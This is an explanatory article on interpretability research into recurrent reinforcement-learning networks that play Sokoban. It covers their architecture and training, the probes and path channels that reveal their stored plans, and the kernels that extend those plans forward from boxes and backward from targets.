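# How forward and backward planning forms during training in Sokoban recurrent networks

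## Sokoban, the recurrent network and its training

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target square. Computer scientists use it as a benchmark for planning because a player who doesn't plan ahead tends to get stuck. Since 2019, researchers have also trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next, to play the game from reward alone, with no search procedure and no model of the rules, and then looked for signs of planning. The trained networks store future moves in particular parts of their internal state and extend these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Much less is known about how this planning forms during training. The little direct evidence comes from two networks that differ in their input, their reward and the length of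 their training.

### The puzzle and its levels

The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks it, neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes.

That last rule makes mistakes permanent. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right, so a box that touches the right-hand wall can never leave it. The box can still slide up and down, but the level is lost if no target lies along that wall. A box in a corner cannot move at all. A push that puts a box on a target can also ruin a level if the box then blocks a corridor that another box needs. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a plain-language account from the research organisation FAR.AI, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call such moves "myopically good".

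Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete on boards of unlimited size. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case. Small boards are easier. A*, a standard search algorithm, took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on one processor when FAR.AI ran it on the levels described next.

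Those levels come from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues released in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8×8 playable area. The *unfiltered* set (900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing) comes straight from a random generator. The *medium* set has 450,000 and 50,000, and the *hard* set has 3,332 in total.

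The names of the harder sets have a specific meaning. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small version of their network, wiped its memory before every move, and got it to the point of solving about 95% of unfiltered levels. Then they generated fresh levels and kept those that it failed ten times. For the hard set they trained a larger network on a mixture of levels until it solved around 85%, and again kept what it failed ten times. So difficulty here means difficulty for a particular network, and the medium levels are ones that defeat a player with no memory. The whole board is visible at all times, so memory adds no facts about the puzzle. What it adds is computation carried over from earlier moves. (The filtering network was also smaller, so some medium levels may only call for more capacity.)

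### How the network works

The network's basic operation is the convolution. It takes a grid with one number for each square of the board and computes a new number for each square as a weighted sum over that square and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. The table of weights is called the *kernel*. A 3×3 kernel covers a square and the eight squares around it, so one convolution moves information by at most one square. If the only non-zero weight is in the middle-left cell, the kernel shifts the whole grid one square to the right.

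A network has many such grids, called *channels*. One channel might be active on target squares, another on squares from which a box will move down. Each pair of input and output channels has its own kernel. Because the kernel's weights are the same on every square, a rule learned in one part of the board applies everywhere. Some channels persist over time and make up the *hidden state*.

Guez and colleagues, then at DeepMind, stacked ConvLSTM layers into an architecture now known as the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with gates that control what it stores and what it passes on, and a ConvLSTM computes those gates by convolution. The version that did best in most of their games, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. A *tick* is one run through the three layers. Each layer has 32 hidden channels, for 96 in all.

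An encoder comes first and turns the picture of the board into 32 channels, $e_t$. After that, each layer $d$ at each tick $n$ computes four gates, which go by the letters $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$. As Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, write them for the network that FAR.AI trained, all four have the same form:

$$x_d^n = \phi_x\left(W_{xe}^d * e_t + W_{xh_1}^d * h_{d-1}^n + W_{xh_2}^d * h_d^{n-1} + b_x\right), \qquad x \in \{i, j, f, o\}$$

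The star stands for convolution, the $W$s are kernels and $b_x$ is a constant. The inputs are the encoded picture, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own output one tick earlier. The function $\phi_x$ squashes the result: for $i$ and $o$ it is tanh, which gives a value between −1 and 1, and for $j$ and $f$ it is the sigmoid, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The layer then updates its cell state $c$ (its internal memory) and its hidden state $h$ (what other layers receive):

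$$c_d^n = \left(j_d^n \odot i_d^n\right) + \left(f_d^n \odot c_d^{n-1}\right), \qquad h_d^n = o_d^n \odot \tanh(c_d^n)$$

Here $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. $i$ supplies new content, $j$ sets how much of it enters, $f$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and $o$ scales what the layer passes on. The original DRC uses a sigmoid for $o$, which can only scale the output down. FAR.AI's tanh can also flip its sign, and the planner that this network learned uses negative values.

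Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each of the four gates ($f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$), the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$ with its average value at the first tick of every move. Replacing $f$ reduced the network's performance by 2.7%, and replacing $c$ reduced it by 21%. Replacing $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ left the network unable to solve any levels. The cell state, normally an LSTM's memory, therefore plays a minor role here. Most of what the network retains passes through $h$ and the kernels $W_{xh_2}$ that read it back in, so those kernels are the natural place to look for the planning rules.

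The output of the third layer also feeds back into the first at the next tick, and every layer receives the encoded picture directly. An extra input channel marks the edge of the board, because a convolution otherwise has no information about position. The most important addition is *pool-and-inject*. For each channel, the network takes the maximum and the average over the whole board, mixes these values linearly, and feeds the result to every square at the next tick. This carries information across the board in one step but loses where the activity was. When Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject, the network learned much more slowly at first but reached the same final performance.

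Information that has to keep its position on the board travels more slowly. Three layers and three ticks make nine successive convolutions per move, so a signal can travel at most nine squares through these kernels between one move and the next. The encoder adds to this range. In the FAR.AI network it consists of two 4×4 convolutions with nothing non-linear between them, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine them with a gate's own kernel into a single 9×9 kernel. Each gate on each square therefore reads the raw picture about four squares out in every direction before any recurrent computation.

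After the third tick, the last layer's hidden state goes to a fully connected layer with 256 units, which feeds two outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each move, and the *value* is a single number estimating the reward still to come. In the FAR.AI network, this final stage has about 0.8 million of the 1,285,125 parameters, so the recurrent part that holds the plans is quite small.

### Learning from reward

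Training is by reinforcement learning: the network plays, receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that moves which led to more reward become more likely. Both networks learned with IMPALA, a method that trains the policy and the value together. If $g_t$ is the (discounted) reward that followed move $a_t$, and $v_t$ is the value estimate before it, the policy's weights shift in the direction

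$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

Training makes a move more probable if it turned out better than the estimate and less probable if it turned out worse. This is *model-free* learning, because the procedure does not involve predicting how a move will change the board. A model-based system such as DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of the game and uses it to run an explicit search.

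The FAR.AI network receives a reward of −0.1 per step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and +10 for solving the level. Sébastien Racanière and colleagues designed this scheme in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), because random play almost never solves a level, so a reward only for solving it would give the agent almost nothing to learn from. The penalty per step encourages speed, and the −1 stops the agent from collecting points by pushing the same box on and off a target. Solving the level is always the best policy, but the agent gets +1 for putting a box on a target even if that push makes the level unsolvable.

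The median solution in the unfiltered training set takes 30 steps, so a clean win is worth about 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 before discounting. Training discounts future reward by a factor of 0.97 per step, so at the start of the level, a +10 that is 30 steps away is worth about 4. A box that the agent could place in five moves is worth about 0.86. Even with discounting, then, the agent does better to avoid an early push that would lose the level, provided the network can recognize such a push.

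Guez and colleagues argued that a DRC trained this way behaves like a planner. They set aside the network's internals and tested whether it could handle unfamiliar situations, learn from little data, and make use of extra time to think, as a planner should. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels, against 96% for a large non-recurrent network (a ResNet) with far more parameters and 56% for value iteration networks, whose structure imitates a planning algorithm. With only 10,000 levels to train on, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a one-layer, one-tick DRC did 33.5 points worse. After training with four boxes, DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% on levels with seven. Extra steps at the start of a level also helped on medium levels.

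None of this settles how the network does it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a set of complicated learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so they and the FAR.AI group went on to examine the activations and weights.

### The two networks

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and released the FAR.AI network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). The 2025 work later found *path channels* in this network, which are channels that store planned moves. Bush and colleagues read plans out of their Cambridge network with probes, which are simple classifiers they trained on its activations. Both networks are DRC(3,3)s with 32 channels per layer, trained on the same 900,000 unfiltered levels.

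| | FAR.AI network | Cambridge network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | colour image, one pixel per square | seven yes/no values per square |
| Board | 10×10, including a ring of wall | 8×8, no ring of wall |
| Actions | four moves | four moves, or stand still |
| Encoder kernels | 4×4 | 3×3 |
| Reward per step | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Training length | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| Parameters | 1,285,125 | – |
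| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The two networks were trained with different step penalties. For the FAR.AI network, ten wasted moves cancel the reward for placing a box. For the Cambridge network it takes a hundred, nearly a whole episode, so it had much less incentive to finish quickly. Guez and colleagues also print −0.01 per step, although they say that they follow the 2017 scheme.

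### Two clocks

These networks change on two timescales, within a puzzle and over training. Within a puzzle, a 30-move solution takes 90 ticks. The weights stay fixed during those ticks, and only the hidden state changes as the network builds and revises its plan for that puzzle.

The slow clock counts training steps, which are moves made in the game during training, and the weights change over these steps. FAR.AI ran 256 games in parallel and collected 20 moves from each per round of training, so one round used 5,120 steps and the full run took 391,200 rounds. At 100 million steps, the FAR.AI network already solved 95.4% of unfiltered test levels but only 47.9% of medium ones. The medium figure reached 76.6% by the end of training and was still rising.

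Whether planning forms in stages concerns changes over training, not over the ticks within a puzzle. Suppose a fully trained network, one tick into a puzzle, shows a short stretch of path next to a box and nothing near the target. This is evidence about the order in which the network fills in a plan, but not about which of its kernels formed first in training. A half-trained network might show the same short stretch because it has not yet learned to extend paths, and more ticks would not change that. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, and they need to run each checkpoint for the same number of ticks on the same puzzles.

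Step counts are not directly comparable between the two networks because their learning rates fell at different speeds. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, started at 0.0004 in both runs and fell linearly. It reached zero at 250 million steps in the Cambridge run, but came close to zero only at 2 billion in the FAR.AI run. By 125 million steps, it had halved in the Cambridge run and dropped by about 6% in the FAR.AI run. A component that appears at some step count in one network may therefore not appear at the same count in the other, even if components form in the same order in both.

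## How the trained network stores a plan

Researchers have to be able to recognise a plan in a trained network before they can tell when plans first appear during training. They can do this with the probes that Bush and colleagues trained on the Cambridge network, or more directly with the path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the FAR.AI network.

### Reading the plan with probes

Whether a box can move depends only on the squares around it, so Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would store its plan square by square. They defined two labels for every square of the board. *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event does not happen again before the episode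 ends.

These labels depend on the moves the network later makes, so they cannot be determined from the board alone. Bush and colleagues let the network finish each episode, then labeled every earlier position. A probe that predicts the labels well is therefore predicting the network's own future moves, which may differ from a good player's. A half-trained network also moves differently from a finished one, so anyone studying a network over training has to retrain the probe at each checkpoint.

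The probes are linear. A 1×1 probe takes the vector $g$ of 32 cell-state activations on one square of one layer, after the last tick of a move, and computes a score for each class $k$:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

The probe predicts the class with the highest score. It has 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five classes, and uses the same weights on every square. A 3×3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. Probes this small have little capacity to compute a plan, but Bush and colleagues tested this by training identical probes on the raw board. If those did as well, the network's activations would add nothing. Each probe was trained on 3,000 episodes (about 107,000 positions) and tested on 1,000 episodes from levels outside the training set.

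Accuracy would be a poor measure here. The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues used *macro F1* instead. For one class, precision $P$ is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the squares in that class that it finds. The F1 score combines the two, and macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes:

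$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives the macro F1 for each kind of probe, which is the unweighted average of the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each class. A rare class therefore counts as much as "never". On box pushes, the 1×1 probe of the raw board scores 0.96 for "never" and 0 for up, down and left, so its macro F1 is about 0.25.

| Probe reads | Agent, 1×1 | Agent, 3×3 | Box, 1×1 | Box, 3×3 |
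|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

All three layers carry the plan. The wider probe roughly doubles the score on the raw board but adds at most 0.08 on the network's state, and probes of 5×5 and 7×7 squares add little more. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the plan for each square at that square's position in the grid. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the Cambridge group's plain-language summary of the study, attributes this to the architecture. A ConvLSTM's state has the same layout as the board, so the network can learn to use it as a rough model of the board without having one built in.

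Bush and colleagues also tried labels without the direction, which recorded only whether the agent would visit a square or push a box off it. Scores rose only slightly, so the network represents the direction too. They also reversed the labels, using the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction from which a box arrives. The 1×1 probes did moderately worse for the agent and slightly worse for boxes. The original pair fits the game better, because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square.

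The network seems to store its plan as a map, with an arrow on each square that the agent or a box will leave or enter, rather than as an ordered list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's move up to 10 steps ahead, letting each probe read an entire layer (10,240 parameters). These probes did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board. The arrows alone do not determine the order of events, such as which of three boxes goes first.

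The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with some mistakes, most of which disappear within a few moves. Box routes contain far fewer mistakes than agent routes, where mistakes tend to occur when the agent is walking without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues take this to mean that the network mainly plans routes for the boxes and then adds the agent's movements where it needs them.

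### Changing the plan to change the moves

A probe can pick up information that the network holds but does not use. To find out whether the plan drives behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited it. They took the weight vector $w_k$ that a 1×1 probe had learned for class $k$ and added it to the cell state on a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

If the network uses this representation, adding the vector for "never" should remove the square from the plan, and adding the vector for "right" should put a rightward move there.

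Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels to test this. In an Agent-Shortcut level, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short route or a long one. In a Box-Shortcut level, three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can reach its target by a short route or a long one. The network normally takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added "never" along the short route. They also added the matching direction on the first square of the long route until the agent had made the first move along it. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection.

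Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the agent levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. In the first and second layers, the agent edits succeeded in 94.6% and 90.1% of levels, and the box edits in 56.2% and 72.7%.

The box result in the last layer is arguably more convincing than the agent result, even though its success rate is lower. Random agent edits succeeded 27.8% of the time on average across five random probes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one probe must have diverted the agent in more than 60% of the levels. Almost any strong edit along the short path may be enough to divert the agent. By contrast, random box edits in the last layer almost never produced the long route, so the learned vectors must carry something specific.

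When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits and added only the direction, success fell much more in the agent levels than in the box levels. They suggest that the network finds the agent's path largely by avoiding certain squares and relies less on avoidance when planning a box's route.

Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the network. In 200 "Cutoff" levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first push puts the near box on its target and permanently blocks the corridor. The network fails all 200 levels unless it gets extra steps before its first move. Adding an arrow that takes the agent into the corridor, or one that moves the near box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise fail. The agent arrow worked well in layer 2, where the box arrow did no better than a random vector.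 In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. To them, this suggests that the network detects the conflict between the two plans in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and then updates the box's route.

All of these levels are simple and hand-built. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on the FAR.AI network, with probes for nearly the same two concepts and levels from the hard set. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To edit the plan, they moved the activations $h$ by the smallest amount that would lift the chosen class's score to a set level $\alpha$:

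$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max\left(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p\right)$$

where $p$ is the probe's weight vector for that class. They also set the scores of the other classes to zero. On average, the box edits changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases and the agent edits in 7.1%.

In many of the failed box edits, a push in the new direction would have left the box stuck, and the network did not make that push. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also computed a "best-case" score, which counts a position as a success if an edit to any of the three alternative directions works. This score was 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

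The agent result seems to contradict the 98.8% in the Cambridge network. The levels may explain part of the gap, because the agent in an Agent-Shortcut level has to walk some distance before it reaches a box, and the later work on channels indicates that agent plans matter only while the agent is walking.

### Path channels

A probe mixes all the channels it reads, so it can show that a plan is present without showing which channels hold it. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the FAR.AI network's hidden state one at a time and found that many of them each track a single kind of move. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, for example, a box-down channel is active on the two squares the box will leave by moving down, and a box-right channel is active on the two squares it will leave by moving right. Taufeeque and colleagues sorted all the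 channels into seven groups.

| Group | Channels | What activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20 (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) | squares from which a box will move in that direction |
| Agent-movement | 10 (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) | squares from which the agent will move in that direction |
| Combined path | 29 | planned moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 (one per direction) | the agent's next move, on the agent's own square |
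| Pooled next action | 4 (one per direction) | the agent's next move, on every square |
| Entity | 8 | targets, and in some cases boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the other 37 are non-path channels. The first layer has nine box-movement channels, the second has seven, and the third has four. All eight next-action channels are in the third layer, whose output the network uses to choose the move.

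The raw activations are less tidy than the table. Some channels mark a planned move with a strongly negative value. Many also store the map shifted by a square or two, so the activation for a box might appear one square above it. Taufeeque and colleagues measured these shifts by regressing each channel's activation on the contents of the board and the network's future moves, displaced by up to two squares in each direction, and keeping the displacement that fitted best. Such shifts would make a 1×1 probe less accurate, which may be one reason wider probes did better on box plans in the first layer of the Cambridge network, though that network's channels may not be shifted in the same way.

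The regression also tests the channel labels. Predictions from the board contents alone had a correlation of 0.21 with the activations of the box-movement channels. Adding future moves raised this to 0.66, and raised the correlation for agent-movement channels from 0.13 to 0.51. For entity channels it rose only from 0.71 to 0.77, as expected for channels that mainly mark where the targets are.

Bush and colleagues probed the LSTM's cell state, while the path channels are in the hidden state, which matters far more for the FAR.AI network's play. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the two states look very similar in their network, so the probes and the channels probably describe the same plan. The probe results for the Cambridge network don't depend on one channel standing for one direction, because a probe would work just as well if the network spread each direction over many channels.

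### Tests of the channel labels

A researcher who labels channels by eye can see patterns that the network doesn't use, so Taufeeque and colleagues ran three further tests.

The first removes a channel's memory. At each step they set the stored value of the chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the observation and the remaining channels. A channel can then still respond to the current board but cannot carry anything over from earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, and doing it to the 37 non-path channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%. The path channels evidently store most of what the network needs to remember, though some non-path channels are clearly useful too. One entity channel combines targets, boxes and the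 agent's future positions, and in Taufeeque and colleagues' notes, disabling it changed the network's play on 18 of 20 levels.

The second test measures how far ahead each channel predicts. It uses the area under the curve, or AUC, which here is the probability that a square where the move happens has a higher activation than a square where it does not. A score of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Some path channels score high for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others for moves from about 10 steps ahead to the end of the episode. Taufeeque and colleagues call these *short-term* and *long-term* channels. They classify seven of the 20 box-movement channels and one of the ten agent-movement channels as long-term. The next-action channels score close to 100%, but only for the next move.

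In the third test, the researchers edited channels directly and counted how often this made the agent take an alternative move, over 10,000 positions. The probe figures are the best-case scores from the 2024 experiments. They suit the comparison because the channel test also counts any alternative move as a success.

| What the researchers edited | Agent took an alternative move |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
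| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing channels has a large advantage for the agent, but for boxes the advantage is under four points and the error margins (±2.1 and ±2.5) overlap, so the box probe may have been almost as effective as the channels for changing the plan.

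The agent-movement channels scored low because they matter only while the agent is walking. While the agent is pushing a box, the box-movement channels determine the move, and editing the agent-movement channels has no effect. The 10,000 positions included both situations, so the 53.2% average includes cases in which the edit could not work.

### Two moves planned for one square

A map with one arrow per square can't represent a plan that pushes boxes across the same square in different directions. Suppose one box has to cross a square going right, and ten moves later a second box has to cross it going down. Box Push Direction records only the next push, so it omits the later one, which the network also needs to store.

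The trained network stores its plan in the long-term channels. Taufeeque and colleagues collected cases in which a square has one push and later another in a different direction. The long-term channel for the later push is active on that square well before the earlier push takes place. The short-term channel for the later push becomes active only after the earlier push is over. In three of the four directions, the long-term activation then fades. For up, one long-term box-up channel keeps firing alongside the short-term ones.

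They traced the handover through the weights for a push to the right followed by a push down. It involves four channels, each named by its layer, counted from zero, and its channel number, so L0H9 is channel 9 in the first layer's hidden state.

- L0H9 is a short-term channel for pushes to the right.
- L0H14 is a long-term channel for pushes down.
- L0H2 and L1H17 are short-term channels for pushes down.

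Before the push to the right, L0H14 already feeds L1H17 through the $o$ gate. At the same time, L0H9 pushes L1H17's $j$ gate close to zero, so almost no new content enters the channel. The $o$ gate then has little to scale, and the signal from L0H14 has little effect.

At the next tick after the agent makes the push, the encoder receives the new positions of the agent and the box and adds values of the opposite sign to the plan, which erases the completed move. L0H9 is no longer active on that square, the $j$ gate opens, and the signals from L0H14 and L0H2 reach L1H17. The push down is now the active short-term plan for the square.

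Directions compete only within the short-term channels, so a long-term channel can hold a move that conflicts with the current one without either suppressing the other.

### From the plan to the next move

The network still has to turn its plan for the boxes into one move by the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process through several groups of channels.

The agent-movement channels start by copying the box plan. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and move down, so the kernel from L1H17 (box down) to L1H18 (agent down) copies the activation one square up. The agent-movement channels then add the walk from the agent's position to the next box, which the box plan lacks. This matches the mistakes that Bush and colleagues saw in the Cambridge network, where the walking parts of the plan were the least reliable.

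The grid next-action channels then pick out the move that starts at the agent's current square. Some of their gates subtract the box-movement channels from the agent-movement channels. The two sets of maps are offset from each other, so the subtraction leaves activity only on the agent's square. At the first tick of each move, another channel (L2H27) helps to isolate this square by marking where the agent is. Each agent-movement channel also suppresses the next-action channels of the other three directions. By the second tick, the grid next-action channel for the coming move is strongly active on the agent's square. Taufeeque and colleagues found the forget gate important only here, where the next-action channels use it to accumulate their signal.

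Pool-and-inject then spreads the peak of each grid next-action channel across every square of the matching pooled next-action channel. This discards the peak's position, but only the direction is needed to choose a move. At the third tick, the final layers use these pooled channels to choose the move. L2H27 is the pooled channel for "left" at this point, although it marked the agent's square at the first tick of the same move.

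### What the labels leave out

Some of the 21 unlabelled channels probably carry faint or mixed pieces of the plan. In the regression test, the contents of the board alone predicted their activations with a correlation of 0.16, and adding the network's future moves raised it to 0.40. The combined path channels reached 0.48, which is not much higher. Taufeeque and colleagues' notes on the unlabelled channels include entries such as "some box-left-moves?" The division between the 59 path channels and the other 37 is partly a matter of judgement, and the roles of a few labelled channels are also uncertain. For example, one combined path channel has a square whose activation rises steadily during the second half of an episode, and the researchers could not determine whether it tracks the time or the expected reward.

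The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another, and then comes back to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot say how or when the network decides to switch. This is consistent with Bush and colleagues' probes, which did not find an ordered list of moves. The path channels hold the route of each box and a coarse division into soon and later, but nobody has found where the network stores the order in which it will move the boxes. Small changes to the board, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change the chosen plan, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not identify why.

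The labels come from close inspection of one network, but an automatic version of the method found path channels in four others that FAR.AI trained from different random starts. The researchers labelled all five networks after training had finished, so a channel that marks box-down moves at 2 billion steps may have had another role, or none, at 10 million.

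## How plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets

The trained network's path channels hold a route from each box to a target, but they are empty at the start of a puzzle. The network has to build the routes within a few moves, and its recurrent convolutions carry information only one square at a time. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), another version of the path-channel paper, traced how the FAR.AI network does this. The encoder first marks short pieces of path beside the boxes, the agent and the targets. Recurrent kernels then lengthen these pieces, tick by tick, until they join up.

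### Where a path starts

The encoder turns the picture $x_t$ into its output $e_t$ in two steps:

$$e_t = W_{E_2} * \left(W_{E_1} * x_t + b_{E_1}\right) + b_{E_2}$$

Each gate then applies a kernel of its own to $e_t$, which for the $o$ gate is $W_{oe}$. As nothing non-linear comes between these three convolutions, and convolution is associative, they merge into the single kernel mentioned earlier:

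$$W_{oe} * e_t = A * x_t + \text{constant}, \qquad A = W_{oe} * W_{E_2} * W_{E_1}$$

The constant combines the bias terms. The equation is slightly inaccurate at the edge of the board, where the kernels extend past the grid. Two 4×4 kernels applied in sequence cover a 7×7 area, and the gate's 3×3 kernel widens this to 9×9.

Merging the kernels makes the weights readable. The encoder's own 32 channels have no fixed meaning, because any reversible mixing of them could be undone in the next kernel without changing what the network computes. The merged kernel $A$ maps the picture's colours directly to a gate. For each hidden channel, it is a 9×9 table with three weights in every cell, one each for red, green and blue. The agent is green, boxes are brown, targets are red, and the blue value is high only on empty squares, so suitable weights can respond to, say, a target two squares to the right.

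In the first layer, the $o$-gate kernels of the box-movement channels start pieces of path at boxes and targets, roughly as follows. In a channel that marks pushes to the right, a box activates squares to its right, and a target activates squares to its left. The squares beside the box begin a possible route. The squares beside the target end one, since a box that enters a target from the left makes its last move from the square on the target's left. The agent can also start a piece of path in the channel's direction.

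Some channels start paths from only one end. The $o$-gate kernel of L0H17, one of the two right-push channels in the first layer, starts paths from the agent and the boxes but not from the targets, so the piece of a right-push path beside the target has to come from another channel or another gate.

A linear kernel adds a separate contribution from each square, so a box contributes the same amount whether or not a target lies ahead of it. The encoder can therefore start paths that lead nowhere, and it can start several for the same box. In one test level, a box can reach its target equally well by moving down then right, or right then down. Both routes were already visible by the second tick of the puzzle, and Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the encoder.

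The longest straight route on the 8×8 playable area takes six pushes, because the agent needs a free square behind the box. Two pieces of path, one from each end and each up to four squares long, could in principle cover it without the recurrent kernels, though the trained weights may not be strong enough at the outer squares. The two pieces can also cover a short route with one corner, as in the test level, where the box's piece forms one leg and the target's piece forms the other. Routes too long for the two pieces to meet, such as those on larger boards, need the recurrent kernels.

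### Lengthening a path

Suppose a right-push channel is active on square $x$, which means that the network plans to push a box right off $x$. This push will put the box on $x+1$, and the simplest continuation is another right push, off $x+1$. Similarly, the simplest way for the box to reach $x$ is a right push off $x-1$.

*Linear extension kernels* implement these two defaults. If $r(x)$ is the channel's activation on square $x$, a stripped-down version of one operation is

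$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = w_0\,r(x) + w_f\,r(x-1) + w_b\,r(x+1)$$

The weight $w_0$ preserves each square's existing activation. A positive $w_f$ passes activation from each square to the one on its right, which extends a path forward from a box. A positive $w_b$ passes activation to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. The formula combines both directions for convenience, but the network uses separate kernels for them.

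*Turn extension kernels* pass activation from a channel for one direction to a channel for a perpendicular direction. For a turn between right and down, the box-down channel on square $s$ receives activation from two places:

- the box-right channel on the square to the left of $s$, because a box pushed right from there lands on $s$ and could then go down;
- the box-right channel on the square below $s$, because a box pushed down off $s$ lands there and could then go right.

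The first case extends a path forward around a corner, and the second extends one backward. A single kernel with two non-zero weights can do both, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network uses the same turn kernels in both directions.

The weights in the linear kernels are larger than those in the turn kernels, which biases the network towards straight routes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the linear weight is 0.5 and the turn weight is 0.2. When a path to the right reaches a square of open floor, that square receives 0.5 in the box-right channel but only 0.2 in each of the box-up and box-down channels. The directions compete on each square, so right starts with a large lead. If there is a wall immediately beyond the square, a stopping signal cancels the push to the right, and the weaker up and down signals can then grow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the same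 order in their talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, where the kernels first lengthen a path along its own direction and then add turns near walls, or near squares that already hold a path in a perpendicular direction.

Their account does not explain why training would favour this, but the rules of the game suggest a reason. After pushing a box to the right, the agent is on the box's left. To push it down next, the agent has to walk to the square above the box, which takes at least two extra moves. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so pushing a box along a straight route loses less reward than pushing it along an equally long route with corners.

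Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a *transition model*, the part of a planning program that specifies which positions can follow from which. The kernels between path channels capture one rule of Sokoban, that a pushed box moves to the next square in the direction of the push. They don't encode whether that square is a wall or whether the agent can get behind the box, so other signals have to correct the path in those cases.

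The agent-movement channels have linear extension kernels of their own, which also work forward and backward and build the agent's walk to a box.

### A corridor worked through

A straight corridor shows the benefit of growing a plan from both ends. Its squares are numbered from left to right, with the agent on square 0, a box on square 1 and a target on square 8. The box needs seven pushes to the right, one off each square from 1 to 7. Suppose the encoder marks only the two ends of this route, squares 1 and 7, and each operation extends a path by one square.

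| Operations | Active squares, growth from both ends | Active squares, growth from the box only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1–2, 6–7 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 1–3, 5–7 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1–7 | 1–4 |
| 6 | 1–7 | 1–7 |

The two pieces meet at square 4 after three operations, whereas growth from the box alone takes six. Planning a straight route of $n$ pushes takes $n-1$ operations if the plan grows from one end and $\lceil (n-2)/2 \rceil$ if it grows from both. For a 30-push route, this is 29 operations versus 14. The network performs nine successive convolutions per move, so it would complete this plan during the fourth move with growth from one end and during the second with growth from both.

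This is an idealisation. The encoder may mark more than one square at each end, which shortens the process. Activations also vary in strength rather than being on or off. They pass through squashing functions and gates that multiply one another, and they weaken with distance. A square may therefore need several operations before its activation is strong enough to extend the path.

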